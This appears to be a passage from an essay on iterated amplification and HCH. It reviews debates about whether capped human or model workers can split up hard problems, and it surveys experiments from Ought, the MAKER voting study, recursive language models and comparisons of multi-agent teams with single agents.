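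Wentworth thinks bureaucracies are short of good interfaces rather than good intentions, since most people in them are decent and honestly trying to help. A good interface divides a problem so that the people working on one part need to know little about the others. People can reuse existing interfaces, such as those on an assembly line, but find it hard to invent new ones. Wentworth added that examples of tasks that split well are not enough for amplification, because a single subproblem that people can't split without missing something crucial may spoil the whole answer.

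One reader objected that companies with more employees obviously achieve more. Wentworth agreed that a hundred people can do more in a month than one person, since they have a hundred times as many hours. But amplification requires them to do so without any one of them doing a large share of the work. The reader was defending claim 1, and Wentworth was attacking claim 2.

Another commenter, who had spent years on engineering teams, accepted the first claim but rejected the second. Ten people can design a better device than any of them could alone, but in the commenter's experience they have to explain things to each other constantly, until they all understand much of the same material. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is to change an algorithm, and somebody has to know enough about both to notice this. The commenter expected the project to collapse if a hundred people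 each had a tenth of the time.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who is himself skeptical of HCH, thought Wentworth was too confident that lessons from companies would apply to it. Employees have different interests, and they are expensive, so companies have to limit the number of people who coordinate, whereas HCH has unlimited copies of one person. Dai argued that economists' explanations of waste in organizations depend on people wanting different things, and that most of the waste would disappear from their models without that assumption.

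Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people where hardly anyone competed for credit, yet they had plenty of coordination problems. Dai still wanted to know why shared goals and unlimited free labor would not be enough to overcome these problems.

Rohin Shah pointed to two further differences. Every unit in amplification is the same model, so developing an elaborate working procedure for a billion units takes no more effort than for ten, whereas a company has to train each employee. The groups can also become enormous. After 100 rounds of training in which each agent can ask two subquestions, the model approximates a group of about 2¹⁰⁰ agents (more than 10³⁰), which could use strategies that no human organization can. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures but said that researchers should already be testing it on people if so much depended on it. He rejected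 the point about size because human bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

Shah had also predicted the relay's difficulties before anyone played. For one hard problem, he forecast a slowdown of more than 50-fold, which would have required over 1,500 players. For a 45-minute problem, he thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the earlier notes and work out the answer alone. He would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns.

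Shah and Wentworth disagree about amplification but expected similar results from the relay, so its outcome could do little to settle their dispute. A better test would give one group of players several weeks to develop a procedure and then measure how well they solve new problems. If practiced groups still failed, Shah's point about procedures would be much weaker.

### Judges who see one step of an argument

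By 2019, Ought had moved from asking capped workers for answers to asking them to check an expert's answer. In its 2020 study, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true. In the largest version, several subclaims supported the main claim, and short quotations from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

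Each judge saw only one step of the argument and did not read the review. Some estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others estimated how likely one subclaim was, given the quotations for and against it.

At least four judges rated each step, and the researchers combined their ratings by taking a chosen percentile. For example, if four judges gave 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, the 25th percentile would be 17.5 percent. A step counted as valid if the combined rating was above a chosen threshold, and the method accepted the main claim only if every step was valid. This rule makes sense because one bad step can ruin a good argument, but it rejects more true claims as the tree grows. If judges correctly passed nine out of ten sound steps, the method would accept a true claim with one step 90 percent of the time, and a true claim with five steps only 59 percent of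 the time.

Ought collected 2,722 judgments and had 49 trees with enough ratings at every step. Its best results at each depth were:

| Depth | What each judge saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 | The claim with quotations for and against | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | One step of the two-layer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

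(The counts for depths 0 and 1 include the two trees that lacked enough ratings at depth 2.)

Accuracy rises with depth, but a method that rejected every claim would have scored 0.51. The researchers also chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping at least 80 percent of accepted claims true. At depth 2, the 25th percentile and a 50 percent threshold would have lowered accuracy to 0.59. The gap between depths 1 and 2 amounts to about two trees, and Ought says its results don't show whether the difference is significant.

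These settings affected the results so much because the judges disagreed widely about the same step. The judges also tended to believe what they read, and their average rating was above 50 percent for most steps, even for claims that an expert had written to be false. The best setting at depth 2 was the first percentile, which in practice means trusting the most skeptical judge of each step.

Some of the errors came directly from the small contexts. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. It was supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature people in their twenties. Someone who read the whole review could tell this from details such as one character being a college graduate, but the details were too scattered to fit in a 200-character quotation.

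The same problem affected true claims. A critic might spend two paragraphs describing what makes a film avant-garde without ever using the word, so no short quotation would show that the film is avant-garde. Ought also examined nine false claims that judges accepted at one setting. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations from the review, and so could not point out what the argument lacked.

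The people who split up these arguments had read the entire review, so only the judges were capped workers. The study therefore tests whether capped judges can check an expert's work, which is easier than what claim 2 requires. In a tree made up only of capped judges, they would have to decide which subclaims mattered without any of them having read the entire review. Ought proposed deeper trees and rebuttals in the expert's own words as remedies but had not yet tried them.

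### How errors add up, and how voting removes them

With language models, researchers can use far more workers than Ought could recruit. EleutherAI, an open research group, tried an early version with GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, using nested sums such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. On the simplest problems, GPT-3 was right 15 percent of the time when it gave the answer directly and 66 percent of the time when it first wrote out the intermediate steps, following ten worked examples from the researchers. Padding the direct version with blank space to the same length did not help, so the longer text alone can't explain the gain.

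With two more levels of nesting, accuracy fell to 17 percent, against less than 2 percent for direct answers. Three levels at 66 percent each would have given 29 percent, so individual steps also became less reliable as the problems grew. Splitting helped on these problems, where someone had already made the steps explicit. On multiple-choice word problems, GPT-3 scored close to the 20 percent expected from guessing, with or without worked solutions to copy. The researchers suspected that these solutions left out large conceptual leaps.

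*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that workers can keep errors from accumulating if the steps are small enough. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. The best reasoning models of the time could usually manage five or six disks but failed almost completely beyond that.

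In their system, MAKER, each call to a model makes only one move. The call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no earlier history. It returns the next move and the new position, which go to the next call.

If each call is right with probability p, all s calls in a chain are right with probability pˢ. A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves has a 36 percent chance of finishing the ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves. Its chance with 20 disks is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. To finish 20 disks 95 percent of the time, a model working without correction could make only about one mistake in 20 million moves.

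MAKER therefore asks several calls for the same move and keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer. If errors are independent, the right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, a step goes wrong about once in a billion times, so the chance of even one error in the whole chain is only about one in a thousand. The same formula gives the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error for other values:

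| Errors per call | k = 1 (no voting) | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | almost 0 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 34% | 98.9% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 97.6% |

The required k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long chains remain practical. This works only if each worker has very little to do. At one error per thousand moves, a worker that made 10,000 moves in one go would get them all right only about once in 22,000 attempts, too rarely for the correct answer to win a vote.

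Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with k = 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning. The model made every move correctly. Small models of this kind made about as few errors per move as more advanced reasoning models, so the researchers could choose a model mainly by price.

Voting fails when the workers tend to make the same mistake. If a model gets a step right only 40 percent of the time and its errors all agree, a vote with k = 3 lowers the chance of a correct result to 23 percent. One such step would be enough to ruin the chain. Meyerson and colleagues found a few steps with unusually high error rates, including one that needed 18 rounds of voting. They reduced the problem by throwing out any response that was very long or badly formatted, since either was a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Their method also needed answers that matched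 exactly, as puzzle moves do, so it would be hard to apply to assessments of a transit system, which usually don't match.

Meyerson and colleagues chose the step size and supplied the strategy. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the worker moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, the worker makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. A worker can follow these instructions without understanding why they solve the puzzle. The researchers supplied the strategy to separate execution from insight, and they noted that models asked for a strategy most often suggest this one.

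MAKER therefore answers one serious objection to claim 2, namely that small errors must overwhelm a large tree. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question about Hessian-free optimization, because he explicitly excluded workers who blindly execute somebody else's program. Meyerson and colleagues recognize this gap and write that the reach of their method depends on whether some important problems have no suitable decomposition, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

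### When ordinary code does the split-off parts

More recently, Gowda (2026) found in *Decompose, Don't Expand* that splitting a task made very weak models score almost as well as strong ones, which can look like direct support for claim 2. The study compared nine models, from one with 494 million parameters that runs on a personal computer to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The models turned written requests into edits of a three-dimensional scene. To do this, a model has to choose an operation, find the parts of the scene it applies to, and read off values such as a size. Some requests contain several operations, and sometimes the model has to name an unlabeled part.

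At first each model did the whole task. Gowda then moved the selection of parts, and every unambiguous choice of operation, into ordinary code that runs before the model sees the request. The scores of the smallest model and Fable changed as follows:

| Part of the task | Smallest model, before | Fable, before | Smallest model, after | Fable, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the operation | 9% | 100% | 86% | 86% |
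| Finding the parts | 5% | 68% | 91% | 91% |
| Reading off values | 68% | 95% | 86% | 91% |
| Several operations in one request | 0% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Naming an unlabeled part | 67% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Overall | 27% | 89% | 85% | 90% |

All nine models scored 86 percent on choosing the operation, and eight of them scored 91 percent on finding the parts. Gowda explains that the scores match because "no model performs them at all". Code does both steps and gives the same result whichever model comes after it. Fable had done better alone at choosing the operation than the code did.

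So the weak model caught up because a programmer had solved the difficult part in advance, not because it worked with other weak models. The programmer wrote the code, defined a fixed list of operations and named the objects in the scene so that the code could look them up. Gowda counts this labor as a drawback of the method.

The models still had to read off values and settle ambiguous choices, but the stronger ones kept a clear advantage only in naming unlabeled parts. Naming makes up only nine of the 88 test items, so it hardly affects the overall scores, and the gap between 67 and 100 percent is three items. Gowda says the job "does not decompose", but this means that it doesn't decompose into exact rules. The experiment didn't include dividing the naming of a shape among several calls to a weak model, so it leaves open whether a tree could do it.

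The result fits the earlier dispute surprisingly well. Christiano had argued that people can distribute anything they can formalize, and Gowda's code shows how much a good formalization can accomplish. Strong models still had an advantage in producing the names the formalization depends on. Critics of claim 2 have the most doubts about this kind of work, where someone has to decide what the pieces are before anyone can divide them up.

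### Letting the model find the split

In 2019, Ought experimented with splitting questions automatically using GPT-2. The system broke up questions such as which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last, looked up the parts on Google and combined the results. It answered about 30 percent of such questions correctly.

Alongside the Hanoi puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that went further by not telling the model how to divide the problem. GPT-4.1 mini had to multiply two five-digit or six-digit numbers. Some calls to the model proposed ways to split a task into two simpler ones and recombine the results, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated up to a fixed depth of five. As the researchers increased the number of votes, the system reached a perfect score on five-digit numbers and about 95 percent on six-digit numbers, well above the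 score of a single call.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing claim 2, because the same small model chose the splits, solved the parts and judged the results. But multiplication has a standard method that appears many times in any language model's training data, so the model may have needed only to recall a good decomposition. The experiment also varied the number of votes but not the depth, so it can't show whether a larger tree would keep improving on harder problems.

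Researchers have since built more general systems in which a model decides how to divide its own work. *Recursive Language Models*, first released in December 2025, describes a system in which a model examines a long input and then writes code that passes parts of it to further model calls. The paper reports that the choice of split can greatly affect the result, especially when the input is dense with information. With GPT-5, adding examples of good splits to the instructions improved both the first split and the final score. The first split mattered even though the system often recovered from a bad one.

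GPT-5 was a strong model when the researchers tested it, and it still benefited from being shown how to divide the work. A weak worker at the top of a tree would probably need such guidance even more. If a stronger person or model writes the guidance, part of the tree's ability comes from outside the tree.

MAKER and Gowda's editor relied on a fixed decomposition, but a model can instead be trained to split tasks well. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains agents that can hand subtasks to new instances of themselves. The model learns when to delegate, how to describe each subtask and how to combine the results, and it decides how many subtasks to create.

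It also makes the quality of a split harder to measure. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) points out that a reward for solving subtasks doesn't measure whether they were the right subtasks to create. An agent that invents a subtask also has no answer key for it, so it has to judge for itself whether the work succeeded. The paper trains one model to split tasks, solve them and evaluate the results. Its reward for good splitting adds little when the subtasks are shallow and nearly independent, and helps more when they depend on each other. A fair test of claim 2 with these capped agents would therefore need tasks whose parts depend on each other.

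## Comparisons of many strong copies with one

Claim 1, that coordinated copies do better than one copy, is easier to test than claim 2 because it doesn't require weakening the workers. Researchers can have several instances of a strong model work on a task together and compare the result with what one instance achieves alone.

The best-known result of this kind comes from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025). A lead agent starts three to five subagents at once, and this team did 90.2 percent better than a single agent running Claude Opus 4 on an internal research test. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the search and found the answers, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed. Willison had been skeptical of multi-agent systems until he read the account.

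The 90.2 percent is a relative gain. If scores on the test stop at 100 percent, the single agent scored at most 53 percent, which left a lot of room for improvement. The team also mixed models, with Sonnet 4 workers under an Opus 4 lead, so the result doesn't directly compare many identical copies with one. Using a smaller model for the workers makes the gain more impressive, if anything, although different models may also make different mistakes and so make up for each other's weaknesses.

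Teams also use far more computation than single agents. Anthropic found that agents typically use about four times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as ordinary chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Token use alone explained 80 percent of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Together with the number of tool calls and the choice of model, it explained 95 percent. Anthropic concluded that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem.

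This correlation doesn't show that a single agent with the same number of tokens would do as well. The agents in Anthropic's system could take in only 200,000 tokens at a time, so a single agent given more tokens would have had to drop or condense much of what it had read.

A newer result shows a much smaller gain. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the best single agent scored 83.73 percent on BrowseComp and a team scored 86.57 percent, with about a sixth fewer errors. We can't infer a trend from this result and the earlier one, because they come from different tests, but a team has little room to improve on a single agent that already scores 84 percent.

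### Three sources of a team's advantage

A team can outperform a single agent because it uses more computation, because each agent's context is less full, or because dividing the work itself helps. Most comparisons don't separate these effects, and each needs its own control.

The simplest explanation to rule out is that a team does better because it uses more computation. Experimenters give the single agent the same budget of tokens, money or model calls as the team.

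Relief from a full context matters because models get worse as their input grows, even when it contains everything they need. Subagents avoid this by working in separate contexts, which *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes with a function Π. If x is all the text so far, an ordinary model reads all of x, while a recursive model reads only Π(x), the part that belongs to the current subproblem. Summarizing old text and retrieving only the relevant passages are other choices of Π, which a single agent can also use. Experimenters can therefore isolate the effect of this relief by changing the size of the context, or by giving the single agent some other way to keep text out of it.

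To measure the effect of dividing the labor, experimenters keep the model, the tools and the budget the same and change only how many workers share the job. Dividing the labor may help because a worker with a narrow job does it more carefully, or because a coordinator notices that a report lacks evidence.

Claim 1 allows all three, but the source still matters for iterated amplification. If extra computation were the only source, X could learn just as much by reasoning for longer on its own, and H's way of splitting the questions would add nothing to X's ability.

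### Giving one agent the team's budget

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a team of agents with a single agent on the same budget. The team's orchestrator has to delegate because it can't see part of the task and may not use tools or answer by itself. In the budget comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was both the orchestrator and the single agent. The single agent could reason, reflect and revise until it had spent as much money as the team spent on average for that kind of task.

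The team still beat a single agent with the same budget on three of four tasks. On writing long survey articles, Haiku scored 26.19 in an ordinary run, 31.25 with the team's budget, and 40.50 as the leader of a team. The larger budget alone closed just over a third of the gap between the ordinary run and the team. The team also won at answering questions about many documents and at filling in large tables from the web.

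The team did worse on root cause analysis, in which agents work out from logs and other records why software failed. We can learn little from this, because Haiku scored only about 3 out of 100 in an ordinary run and 2 with a team.

The subagents came from a pool of six small models, and Gao and colleagues think their complementary abilities contributed to the gain. Just passing the job to a better model can't explain the gain, because Haiku's team scored 40.36 on the questions about many documents, while no model in the pool scored more than 20.10 alone. These documents contain over 200,000 tokens on average, and revising an answer doesn't shorten them. The equal budget therefore removes the team's advantage of extra computation, but the team still benefits from avoiding a full context.

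*Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same model in every role, which is closer to claim 1. It tested seven models on 1,514 tasks that require combining evidence from files, databases, documents and the web. In the team version, a planner without tools splits the question, specialists look for the parts of the answer, and a verifier accepts their results or sends them back. GPT-5.5 scored 21 percent alone and 35 points higher as a team.

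The researchers then tried to get the same improvement from a single GPT-5.5 agent. They forced it to use a tool before answering, or to make as many model calls as the team. Neither change closed more than 37 percent of the gap with the team. The agent took one action and then repeated the answer it had given before looking.

Working alone, GPT-5.5 answered 54 percent of the questions without using any tool, although its instructions were to compute answers from the data. The team helped because the planner requested evidence and the specialists had to supply it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 25 percent alone, close to GPT-5.5's score, but it already inspected the data without a team, and the same arrangement raised its score by less than one point. So the division of labor helped GPT-5.5 largely by correcting a fault that another model may not have.

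*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with teams on questions that require connecting several facts. Across three model families, single agents consistently matched or beat teams that used the same number of reasoning tokens.

Their explanation uses a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let C be everything in the original context, M a message that one agent writes after reading C, and A the correct answer. Then

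I(A; M) ≤ I(A; C),

where I(A; M) measures how much M reduces the uncertainty about A. An agent that reads only the message can't learn more about the answer than one that reads the whole context. A team therefore can't have an information advantage over a single agent that makes perfect use of its context. Tran and Kiela predict that teams catch up when the single agent uses its context badly or when the team spends more.

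The inequality limits how much information a message contains but not how easy that information is to use. A sorted list of names contains no more information than a shuffled one, but a reader can find a name in it much faster. Real models have limited time and use long contexts imperfectly, so the inequality alone doesn't settle whether a team will help them. The experiments show that a team often doesn't help on this kind of question when the amount of reasoning is the same.

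### Full contexts and long inputs

*OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) simulates the workers to isolate the benefit of relieving a full context. A planning model receives a task already split into subtasks, along with a list of which subtasks need results from which others. It assigns the subtasks to agents and decides how much of each result to pass on. A program then simulates the plan, without any agent doing the work, and calculates how much of the information survives to the end, on a scale from 0 to 1.

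Whenever an agent's memory overflows, the program compresses the contents. Keeping a fraction e of a result preserves e^γ of its quality, where γ is 0.35 for results that are easy to summarize and as high as 1.25 for fragile ones. Halving an easily summarized result leaves 0.5^0.35, or 78 percent, of its quality. Halving it again leaves 62 percent. A single agent with a small context has to compress repeatedly, while a team can spread the material among many memories.

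The researchers ran 50 problems of 10 to 100 subtasks with four context sizes:

| Context, in tokens | Quality with one agent | Quality with a team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.423 | 0.725 | +0.302 |
| 32,000 | 0.649 | 0.821 | +0.172 |
| 64,000 | 0.792 | 0.852 | +0.060 |
| 128,000 | 0.852 | 0.859 | +0.007 |

With the largest context, the team did worse than the single agent in 82 percent of the pairings of a planning model with a problem. The team's average lead stayed slightly positive only because it was ahead by 0.362 on the problems with 100 subtasks, where the single agent still had to compress its memory 240 times on average. On the smaller problems, the team must have been behind by about 0.11 on average.

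The simulated workers don't think, so extra reasoning and more careful work can't contribute to these numbers. But the size of the effect depends on the researchers' assumptions about compression. They compared the simulated scores with the quality of real Claude Code runs for six models and found a correlation of 0.816. Six models is a very small sample, though, and leaving out one of them lowers the correlation to 0.421.

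Adding agents helped only up to a point. When Ren and colleagues raised the maximum from 16 agents to 64, the plans used more than twice as many agents but scored almost the same. What the agents passed to each other mattered more. On the 100-part problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini both used about 63 agents, but Doubao's plans left out an average of 22.7 necessary handovers and had a quality of 0.443, while Gemini's left out 0.07 and had a quality of 0.690.

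*Recursive Language Models* separates the same effect from the division of labor in real runs. Its system keeps the long input outside the model's context. In one version, the model can search the text with code but has to do everything else itself. In the others, it can also make further model calls. GPT-5 had these scores:

| Task | GPT-5 with the text in its context | Text outside, no further calls | One level of calls | Three levels |
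|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code repository | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Questions that draw on 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Labeling and counting nearly every line | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Finding all the pairs of entries that fit a description | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the repository and document questions, almost all the improvement came from moving the text out of the context, which one agent can do alone. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 64 and 94 on these two tasks when the text was in a file.

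The other two tasks require a judgment about nearly every line. A model that can't make further calls tends to fall back on searching for keywords, whereas one that can is able to write code that goes through the text and has each piece read separately. For the pairs, one level of calls raised the score from 43.9 to 58.0 and cut the average cost from $0.69 to $0.33 per task. Neither extra spending nor stronger workers can explain the gain, since the cost fell and the calls went to GPT-5-mini, a smaller model. GPT-5 scored almost nothing when it read the text directly, even though the input was only about 32,000 tokens long and its context holds 272,000. This is some of the best evidence that dividing the work can itself help.

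However, the model has to divide the problem competently. When Qwen3-Coder, an open model, filled all the roles, its score on the repository questions fell from 66 without further calls to 44 with three levels of calls. It often made syntax errors in its code, and each additional level gave it more chances to make them. GPT-5.2 had a similar problem on a test of long chains of reasoning. The recursive system raised its overall score from 38.7 to 50.6 percent, but lowered its score in mathematics from 26.0 to 5.6. When the researchers added hints on how to split the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0 and the overall score to 65.6.

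### Identical copies on easy and hard splits

The broadest comparison of identical copies with one copy comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, alone and in four kinds of team, for a total of 260 configurations. Teams and single agents had the same tools, the same instructions and the same maximum number of steps in total, so each member of a team had fewer steps. With an orchestrator in charge, the average scores were:

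| Task | Single agent | Team with an orchestrator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Across all tasks and all four kinds of team, the average change was −0.3 percent. (The software and command-line figures come from only 20 tasks per model, so the small loss in fixing software amounts to about three tasks out of 160.)

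The transcripts explain the extremes. In financial analysis, one agent can study a company's regulatory filings while another reads the news and a third looks at its operations. The orchestrator then has three thorough reports to combine, whereas a single agent with the same number of steps covers each topic only briefly. In Minecraft, a single agent crafts a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stones into place and crafting the item. The team assigns one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup takes no time and every agent can already see the inventory. Only the third agent does necessary work, and the messages between agents use up part of the budget.

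The gain in financial analysis strongly supports claim 1, because the team had no additional steps. The losses are much weaker evidence against it, because claim 1 allows the group to exceed the budget of one run.

Some of the overhead of teamwork also comes from arrangements that amplification doesn't use. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that a team's token efficiency does not change in proportion to the number of agents, and it recommends structured coordination to limit the overhead. A team of 20 in which everyone talks to everyone else has 190 communication links, while a tree of 20 has 19. In the basic version of HCH, the copies communicate only along the tree's links.

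*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) comes closest to changing only the division of labor. It tested agents on value-added tax (VAT) for 40 invented sales between companies and customers in different countries. Each case had five subtasks: classify the goods, determine which country may tax them, look up the rate, check for exemptions and decide who pays. Santos kept the subtasks, tools, orchestrator and model the same, and changed only how many workers shared the subtasks. One worker got 72 percent of the cases right, five narrow workers got 77 percent, and two arrangements in between got 83 percent.

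The wide worker tended to go wrong early, on which country may tax the sale, while the narrow workers tended to go wrong at the end, on the decision that depends on all the others. Santos also compared a team with a single agent that had the same token budget and no orchestrator. The single agent scored 6.5 points lower, but the margin of error includes zero, so the larger budget might explain the team's advantage. The pilot had 40 cases, which was too few to tell.

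### Strong agents gain less

Iterated amplification needs a group to outperform a single agent at every stage, including the late ones, when X is very capable. Several results suggest that this advantage shrinks as the single agent improves. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents starts to hurt performance once a single agent scores above about 45 percent. This threshold is only a rough guide, because on the command-line tasks an orchestrated team did worse than a single agent that scored well below 45 percent.

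The theory in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) predicts similar behavior. A hierarchy of agents approaches a saturation point, beyond which more workers or levels add very little. Further progress requires agents that communicate more faithfully or whose errors overlap less. Identical copies are at a disadvantage because they tend to make the same mistakes.

The most troubling evidence for claim 1 comes from the strongest models that Sourati and colleagues tested: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. When working alone, these models almost always inspected the data before answering. Orchestration lowered their accuracy by 5 points on average and cost 1.7 times as much. Unlike the losses in Minecraft, this drop in accuracy can't come from a smaller budget.

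Bad checking was part of the problem. The verifier approved 87 percent of these models' wrong answers, but it could also be too strict. On a question about whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud, GPT-6 Astra working alone answered correctly in four calls. In the team, the verifier rejected a table labeled "Fraud and Other" as evidence about fraud, and after 41 calls the team reported that the answer was impossible to determine.

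This result is evidence against one way of organizing copies, but claim 1 requires only that some way works. A coordinator that recognized good answers and left them unchanged would have avoided the loss. Avoiding the loss still wouldn't be enough for training, because X can't learn anything new from a group that only matches one copy. Developers can also use rewards to train orchestrators to delegate better, but these experiments didn't include such training.

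The choice of tasks may make the decline in the team's advantage look worse than it is. On a fixed test, a better model leaves fewer errors for a team to correct. Iterated amplification can move on to harder questions as X improves, and these may again be too long or too varied for one copy. In OrchBench, the team's average advantage nearly disappeared with the largest context, but it was still large on the problems with 100 parts.

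A weak baseline, by contrast, can make teams look better than they are. In SwarmBench's main comparison, a team led by GPT-5.4 averages 50.49 across eight tasks, while the best single agent, GPT-5-mini, averages 24.41. GPT-5.4 doesn't appear as a single agent, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the team from that of its leader.

One SwarmBench result also resembles the late stages of amplification, when a weak coordinator directs stronger copies. The least successful orchestrator was Qwen3-30b-a3b, which is probably weaker than some of the models it directed. Its team did better than any of those models alone on three of the eight tasks and worse than the best of them on the other five. The teams and the single models had different budgets, and the workers were different models rather than copies of one, so this is at most a hint that a weak coordinator's team can sometimes do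 better than its best worker alone, but often does worse.

Claim 1 therefore holds for some tasks and some models. The evidence is good for tasks with parts that agents can work on independently, as in financial analysis, and for tasks that require more careful reading than one context allows. The evidence is much weaker when a strong model can fit the whole task into its context and already works carefully. Nobody has shown that the gain continues through repeated rounds in which the model learns from the group and the group then must beat the improved model.

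These comparisons do not test Claim 2, because none of the workers is weak in the sense that HCH requires. A context of 200,000 tokens holds roughly 150,000 English words, which would take a person about ten hours to read. Even OrchBench's smallest context, at 16,000 tokens, holds about 12,000 words, or 48 minutes of reading. The planner in HCH has only 15 minutes to read, think and answer, and a low-bandwidth overseer sees at most a few dozen words.

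An agent with hours to work and a long context has time to catch up and to understand the whole task before splitting it. Critics of claim 2 object that workers with only a few minutes can do neither. This objection would be just as strong even if teams of strong agents beat single agents at everything.

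## Supervision and training where no answer key exists

The comparisons of teams with single agents relied on known answers or some other way to score the results. Iterated amplification is for questions where people have neither. On such questions, the group's own answers have to serve as training data (claim 4), and the model trained on them has to keep the group's ability and alignment (claim 5).

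### Five puzzles and a program in place of the human

Christiano and colleagues tried the method in 2018 on five kinds of puzzle, with a hand-written program in the role of the human expert H. The model X received a list of facts, such as the 128 connections between 64 points in a network, and a question about them. H never received the whole list, but it could look up one fact at a time, send X easier questions, and combine the answers by a fixed rule.

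| Puzzle | How H splits a question | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a permutation k times | Apply it half as many times, then do that again | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable in a chain of definitions | Look up its definition, then find the values of the two variables it depends on | 6,000 |
| Find the label of a connected group of points | Find a point on the way to the labeled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
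| Find the shortest path in a network | Find the first stop, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Add up a function's values over all strings that match a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

The first puzzle shows how the training works. A permutation σ sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, and σᵏ(x) is the item you reach from x after k steps. Suppose σ sends 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7 and 7 to 3. H can find σ²(1) without help by looking up σ(1) = 4 and then σ(4) = 2. From many answers like this, X learns to apply σ² directly. When the question is σ⁴(1), H asks X for σ²(1) and gets 2, then asks for σ²(2) and gets 3, so the answer is 3. The general rule is

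σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

Once X can handle exponents up to 3, H can use it to reach 7, then 15, 31 and 63. A full tree for σ⁶³ would need 63 separate lookups, as many as following the permutation one step at a time, whereas the trained X answers in one go.

X learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a model that trained on the correct answers. That ordinary training took tens of millions of labeled examples, far too many to collect from an expert. Amplification needed only thousands of queries to H because H′, the model that imitates H, had to learn just the splitting rule, which is the same at every level. It reduced the expert's labor but took about twice as much computing per question as ordinary training.

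The researchers trained X without correct answers, except for the individual facts that H looked up. They made the puzzles larger as X got better at predicting the group's answers, whether or not those answers were right. The experiment therefore clearly supports claim 4 and the part of claim 5 about ability. Puzzles like these can't test whether X would also keep the group's intentions.

H could also check some of X's answers. To find the first stop on the shortest path, H gets one suggestion from X and a second either from X or by picking a neighboring point at random. H looks up whether each suggestion is directly connected to the starting point and rejects any that isn't. A planner has no such lookup for a ridership forecast. If both suggestions are connected, H asks X for distances and keeps the closer one. Early in training X's suggestions are hardly better than chance, so these comparisons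 help only a little, but X can learn from a small improvement.

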